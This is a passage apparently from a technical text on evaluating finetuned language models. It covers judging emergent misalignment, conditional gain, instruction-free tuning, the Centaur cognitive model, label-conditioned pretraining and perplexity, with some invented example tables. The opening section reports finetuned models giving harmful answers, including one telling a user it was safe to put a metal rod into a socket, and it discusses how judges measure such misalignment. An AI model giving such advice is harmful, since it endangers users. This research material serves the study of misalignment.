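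The judge marked many odd answers as misaligned. A model trained on fiction replied to a novice diver's safety question with rambling comic prose. Models trained to write database queries or structured data sometimes answered personal questions in those formats. A model trained on customer support told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket. The students attributed this answer to a lack of knowledge. None of these answers shows that the model acquired harmful aims.

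To correct for this, the students gave the judge a description of the finetuning dataset. They told it to ignore answers that merely carried over the dataset's topic or style and to count only a general shift towards harmful behaviour. The measured rates fell considerably, but traces of misalignment remained on some kinds of question after training on finance and fiction.

One of the original researchers replied that he had checked the judge by hand on GPT-4o's answers, and that its instructions already excluded irrelevant code. In his view, overcounting matters little for showing that emergent misalignment exists, since a rate of 5% would show this as well as 15% would. But it matters a great deal when researchers compare models or datasets, because one dataset's style may carry over more often.

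This problem could affect the comparisons by Li, Dai and colleagues. A model trained on risky financial advice may give such advice whenever a prompt resembles a request for it, and a judge would score those answers as harmful. Part of the correlation with distance could therefore come from the training topic carrying over. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code control guards against this better, because both of their models were trained on code, so any effect of code style should largely cancel out.

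The students' correction could also make a judge too lenient. A developer deciding whether to release a model should count dangerous advice about a socket, because it harms the user whether it comes from ignorance or malice, but a researcher measuring how far a trait has spread should exclude it. Both can avoid relying on the judge's knowledge of the dataset by finetuning a second model on harmless examples in the same style and having the judge score both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

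## Conditioned generation: testing whether the output follows the condition

A control model trained on the same style of text can also help test whether a model's output depends on its prompt as the user intended. The prompt usually sets a condition for the output to follow, such as an instruction, a quality label or a description of a person. Validation loss doesn't isolate this dependence, because a model can also lower its loss by learning what responses look like in general. On biomedical abstracts, style and topic accounted for most of the likelihood gain.

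### Conditional gain

Conditional gain is how much more likely a text is under its own condition than under a wrong or missing one. For a text y with its own condition x and another condition x′,

gain = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′)

In the invented example below, a developer measures the log-probability in nats of one response before and after finetuning. The shuffled prompt comes from another example in the same dataset.

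| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompt | −200 | −150 | +50 |
| Shuffled prompt | −206 | −152 | +54 |
| Conditional gain | 6 | 2 | −4 |

Finetuning raised the log-likelihood of the response by 50 nats under the right prompt and by 54 nats under the wrong one, so the prompt's contribution fell from 6 nats to 2. Before finetuning, the response was about 400 times as probable under the right prompt as under the wrong one. Afterwards, it was only about 7 times as probable. A single text is weak evidence, so a developer would average the prompt's contribution over a held-out set.

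A shuffled prompt only approximates having no prompt, because it can steer the model toward a different kind of response, such as a recipe when the actual response is a poem. An empty prompt avoids this, but a model that has never trained on empty prompts may give a low probability to any response that follows one. Strictly, the probability of a text when the prompt is unknown is the average of its probabilities under all the prompts it might have had. Averaging log-probabilities instead gives a lower figure and so exaggerates the gain. Suppose the response above has a log-probability of −152 under one wrong prompt and −180 under another. Averaging the log-probabilities gives −166 and a gain of 16 nats, while averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm gives −152.7 and a gain of only 2.7 nats.

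Shuffling also can't test whether the output depends on anything the prompts have in common. If every prompt in a dataset includes an instruction to reply politely, the shuffled prompts include it too, so the gain doesn't measure whether the model would reply rudely if instructed to.

A high conditional gain doesn't prove that the model's own samples are good, because the gain is measured on text the model didn't write. For example, the mixture described by Theis and colleagues produces noise 99 times in 100, yet it keeps all of the original model's conditional gain. Mixing in the noise lowers the log-probability of a response by the same 4.6 nats under the right prompt and the wrong one, so the difference between the two log-probabilities stays the same.

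### Training on responses without their instructions

The part of a likelihood gain unrelated to the prompt can still be useful. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) finetuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA dataset after replacing every instruction with an empty string. The models could learn what good responses look like but not which response belongs to which instruction. In a blog post about the paper, Hewitt writes that he had expected this to produce a nonsense model.

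Instead, the models followed instructions fairly well. The table shows how often a judge model preferred their answers to those of the same base model finetuned on LIMA in the usual way, with instructions. Equally good models would score 50%. The table also includes models that Hewitt and colleagues finetuned on a single narrow task, and one that they modified without training.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B (%) | OLMo-7B (%) |
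|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4 | – |

Hewitt and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that the responses reveal their instructions by restating them. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses begin with a restatement, and removing these left OLMo's score almost unchanged. Another possible explanation is that the pretraining data may have contained instructions paired with responses. This is harder to exclude for Llama 2 than for OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include any such pairs.

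The base models usually gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to a different instruction. Hewitt and colleagues tested this on pairs of examples from another dataset, Alpaca. Llama-2-7B ranked the matching response higher 80.4% of the time before finetuning and 77.4% after ordinary finetuning on LIMA. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. This test keeps the instruction fixed and swaps the response, whereas conditional gain keeps the response fixed and swaps the instruction. Short responses tend to be more probable under any instruction, which pulls the ranking score towards 50%, so these figures probably understate how well the models matched responses to instructions.

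The base models evidently gave all good responses too little probability compared with other continuations, such as a further list of questions. Training on responses alone raises the probability of good responses as a group, and the model then uses its existing knowledge to select a suitable one.

The hand-written rules suggest how simple the missing change can be. They adjust the base model's score for each token as it writes:

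1. The score for ending the response rises steadily, reaching an extra 15 after 250 tokens.
2. Fifteen tokens, including "I" and an angle bracket, have their scores changed by a fixed amount at every position.
3. Every token already used in the response loses 1.5, which divides its odds by about 4.5.

None of the rules refers to the instruction, yet together they raised Llama's score from 2.4% to 24.4%. Leaving out any one rule reduced the score to between 10% and 16%.

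The models trained on one task show the same tendency. When asked how the US states got their names, the model finetuned on poems gave an ordinary prose explanation. The mathematics model kept its training format on very similar questions, but on most others it kept only a row of hash signs and a number at the end. The chess model, however, answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because most games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of a response very predictable.

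These are small, older models, and a judge model's preference doesn't measure correctness. But the experiment shows that improvement over a base model is weak evidence that finetuning taught the model to match responses to instructions. The model trained on responses alone is a better baseline, and compared with it, learning from matched pairs raised the win rate from 43% to 50%.

### Predicting what people choose

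The condition is more demanding in psychology experiments, where the prompt contains a participant's instructions and a record of what that person saw and chose, and the model has to predict the next choice. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B finetuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They used low-rank finetuning for one epoch and calculated the loss only on the tokens that recorded a choice.

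The table shows the average loss per choice, in nats, for Centaur, Llama before finetuning, and specialised models from cognitive science. The first row covers people held out of training, and the other rows cover experiments absent from the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
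| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama. On held-out participants, Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether these predictions depend on understanding the task. They altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, in three ways. The first version left out the instructions but kept the record of trials. The second kept only the choices, as a sequence of key presses. The third replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time.

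When the instructions were missing or false, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two. When given only the key presses, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices, and does not truly understand the instructions. But they report that the original prompts gave significantly better predictions than any of the altered ones, so the conditional gain from the correct prompt was positive in every comparison.

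The first and third tests are weaker evidence than the second. A record of trials often reveals how a task works. In one task, for example, people learn which trees to plant, and the record includes the points each tree earned or would have earned. The order to press J conflicts with the record, since the participants went on pressing other keys, and it is reasonable for a model trained to predict what people do to follow the record. The result with bare key presses is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the prompt describes the task.

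Xie and Zhu (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur could beat specialised models without being given any task, and that it did worse than them on other tasks when the history of choices was missing. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects instead that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition, so absurd instructions can make it behave in ways that no person would.

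Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, partly answer the criticism about shortcuts. They finetuned smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from the prompts step by step in 27 experiments. For a choice among k options, random guessing has a loss of ln k. They measured the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survived each change:

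retention = (ln k − loss with the altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with the original prompt)

For example, if the loss on a choice between two options rises from 0.45 to 0.49, retention is 0.20/0.24, or about 84%. The table gives averages over eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Prompt | Retention |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback also masked | −0.12 |
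| Only the choices, with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet masked the details by replacing each one with a vague phrase such as "a shape" or "some points", while keeping the layout of the trials. This made the predictions worse than guessing, so on average the models relied heavily on what participants had seen and been told. Liu and Ding's finding that the instructions matter little also held in this wider test. Their broader suggestion that Centaur succeeds through patterns in the responses held for some tasks but not on average in these smaller models.

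The models scored below chance because they still made confident predictions from masked prompts, which they had never trained on. The negative figures therefore don't show that choice history is useless. Finetuning another model on the choices alone would show how much the history can predict.

Oh and Gobet also found that models that predicted familiar experiments well did not reliably predict new ones well. All 14 of their finetuned models beat the best base model on held-out participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. The eight main models differed by at most 0.03 nats on the familiar experiments and by up to 0.24 nats on the new ones.

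### Predicting a choice and generating a sequence

These losses don't measure how Centaur behaves when it takes part in an experiment by itself. The prompt contains a real person's earlier choices during prediction, but the model's own during generation. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compares prediction with generation on a task with two slot machines. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap after 50 trials.

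A model that usually repeats the previous choice shows how prediction can mislead here. Suppose a player picks the first machine 55 times, notices the change, and then picks the second 45 times. A model that gives a repeat a probability of 0.98 predicts 98 of the 99 later choices almost perfectly and is badly wrong only at the switch, so its average loss is 0.06 nats. When it generates its own choices, it switches machines at random about once every 50 trials, regardless of what the machines pay.

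Centaur had a lower loss than Llama on this task, but when it played the task itself, it adapted less to the swap and in some runs never changed machines. Llama played more like the reference player. This looks like another case of objective mismatch, but the reference player was a standard learning model, so the comparison doesn't directly measure resemblance to humans.

Namazova and colleagues used human data for a second task, in which people choose between two machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but the choices it generated did not show this increase in exploration. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played the same task much like people, with an average reward of 54.1 compared with 52.8 for humans and a similar tendency to explore. The two studies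 used different statistics, and a model can match the average reward while distributing its good choices differently over the trials. An evaluation of generated behaviour should therefore test for the effect the experiment was designed to reveal.

### Labels for good and bad text

A developer can also create a condition by labelling the training data. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did this while pretraining a 124-million-parameter model, which is now mainly of historical interest. A program scored every sentence, for example on how likely it was to be toxic, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. They trained the model on all the text with the usual likelihood objective, then had it generate new text after the "good" label.

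The labelled model's samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. The labelled model still learned from the toxic text, but the label marked that text as different from what it should write. Removing low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it did more damage to general ability than any other method. The labelled model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, and it scored about the same after finetuning on language-understanding tasks.

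Training with labels made the samples somewhat less varied, and a model trained with labels for code style solved fewer programming problems than an ordinary one. When another language model searched for prompts that would elicit toxic text or private information, the labelled model was still up to ten times better than the ordinary one after ten rounds, but its scores were still getting worse and showed no sign of levelling off. The evaluation also used the same scoring programs as the labels, so it would miss any toxic text that those programs don't detect.

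Adding labels later in training worked less well than including them from the start. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 when the researchers added them halfway. The gap was wider when only the last tenth of training had labels. This is a warning for developers who finetune on labelled data, though the result comes from a very small model.

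Conditional gain can badly understate what a label does. Suppose 95% of sentences are good. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | good) = p(good | y) × p(y) / 0.95

Since p(good | y) cannot exceed 1, the label can make a good sentence at most 1/0.95 times as probable as it was without a label. This gain of 0.05 nats would be hard to notice in a validation loss. But the same label can make a bad sentence almost impossible. An average over good texts leaves out this larger effect, so measuring it requires either samples or the probabilities of bad texts under both labels.

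### Requested strength and layout in chess

A condition can seem important to a developer but have almost no effect on the output. In 2024, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to suggest the next move in thousands of chess games. Their standard prompt described a tutor and asked for play at a rating of 2000, the level of a strong club player. Deleting the rating made very little difference. Telling the model it was playing white also made very little difference, even though this was false in half of the games.

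Other seemingly minor changes, such as adding examples of correctly written moves or repeating the task after the game, had large effects. Among prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a chess move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%.

Deleting the rating is only a partial test of whether the model can follow it. The model may play good moves by default, in which case asking for strong play would change nothing. A better test would request several ratings and check whether move quality rises with them. GPT-3.5 made better moves when continuing games between strong players than when continuing games between weak ones, but those games also contain different positions, which could explain some of the difference.

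The researchers then finetuned GPT-3.5 separately with each prompt, using the best of several sampled moves as training data. The five models that received the game so far as one block of standard notation became very similar and usually chose the same moves. Models that received each move as a separate chat message still made more illegal moves, even though the layout conveyed the same information. Their legal moves also seemed worse, but that difference was less clear.

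From this, the researchers argued that a model's performance after finetuning with one prompt format is weak evidence of what it could do with another. One commenter objected that this generalised too far. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in the standard notation, so the effect might be peculiar to chess, and more finetuning might have removed it. The commenter also asked whether the researchers had tuned the learning rate and number of epochs or repeated any runs. These are good reasons to doubt the general claim. The results still show that developers need to keep the layout fixed when measuring the effect of a condition, because changing the layout can have a much larger effect than the condition.

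### The perplexity of generated text

Researchers who test a condition often check that the output is still fluent by measuring its perplexity under a second model. Unlike validation loss, this measure scores generated text. If p is the model that generates the text and q the model that scores it, the average loss of the samples is

entropy of p + KL divergence from p to q

The entropy measures how varied the generated texts are. A generator can therefore get a lower perplexity by resembling the scoring model more closely or by producing less varied text. A generator that always returns the text with the highest probability under q gets the lowest possible perplexity. Reducing variety, for example by sampling at a lower temperature, can lower perplexity without making the text any better.

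Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity with judgements of fluency in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used prompting, finetuning or steering (altering a model's internal activations as it writes) to make models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or socks. A larger model then graded each text, and its fluency grades agreed substantially with the researchers' own.

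Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. Some steered models kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. The finetuned models often wrote elaborate, original sentences that were fluent but had high perplexity. Perplexity is also likely to penalise outputs for following the condition when the scoring model doesn't see it. For example, following the request may put an unexpected sock in the description of a sound, which makes the description improbable.

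The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better and correlated with fluency at 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6, but ten repetitions of it have a ratio of 0.06. The measure probably worked because repetition was the most common failure. It would give a perfect score to a random list of different words, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect the subtler faults of better methods.

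They also found that the more successfully a method introduced a concept, the more alike its texts became. Some similarity is expected when every text is about the same topic, such as carrots, but part of the effect came from models that just repeated the concept's name. These models would have scored highly on a test for the presence of the concept.

Korbak and colleagues avoided rewarding repetition by taking samples from GPT-3, a much stronger model at the time, and measuring the probability their own models assigned to them. A model that can only repeat itself assigns a low probability to such varied text. But this measure still doesn't assess the text the model generates.

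### A procedure for testing conditioned output

Suppose a developer finetunes a model to describe products for a stated kind of reader, such as a child or an engineer. Conditional gain on held-out descriptions is a quick first check because it requires no generated text. If this gain has fallen sharply, the model's predictions may depend less on the stated reader. The main test should use generated text.

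1. Choose a set of products and generate descriptions of each for several kinds of reader. Change only the reader, and keep the rest of the prompt, its layout and the sampling settings the same. Include combinations that were rare in training, such as industrial equipment described for a child, so that the product does not give the reader away.
2. Have people or a judge model score each description for accuracy and for how well it suits a particular reader, without revealing which model or prompt produced it.
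3. Score the same model's descriptions for the wrong reader in the same way. Also train a style-only model on the same descriptions with the readers removed from the prompts, and test it with the readers restored.
4. Measure how much the descriptions vary, both for the same reader and between readers.

The next table gives invented results for descriptions scored on their suitability for engineers.

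| Model | Reader named in the prompt | Suitable for engineers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Engineer | 55 |
| Finetuned model | Engineer | 80 |
| Finetuned model | Child | 74 |
| Style-only model | Engineer | 78 |

Finetuning raised the score by 25 points, but most of that gain appears even when the prompt names the wrong reader. The finetuned model has mainly learned to write descriptions that suit engineers, and perhaps readers in general. Naming the readers in the training prompts added only 2 points over the style-only model. With 400 independent descriptions in each row, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, so those 2 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same products in every row and comparing the scores product by product would make the test more precise.

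These results would satisfy a developer who just wants better descriptions. A developer who promised customers that they could choose the intended reader would need training data with several descriptions of each product, written for different readers. The ordinary model would have to use the intended reader to predict those descriptions in training, while the style-only model would have no way to distinguish them.

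If the model makes a series of decisions, as a simulated participant or an agent does, the test should give the model its own earlier decisions as context. Scoring each decision with a human's earlier decisions as context can make the model look more realistic than it is, as it did with the slot-machine players.

Diversity scores need a reference point, because neither the highest nor the lowest score is best. Human descriptions of the same products for the same readers can provide one. The type-token ratio detects repetition within a description, and the average similarity between descriptions detects repetition across them. The second measure is needed because a model could score well on suitability and respond correctly to every change of reader by memorising one excellent passage for each kind of reader and adding the product's name.
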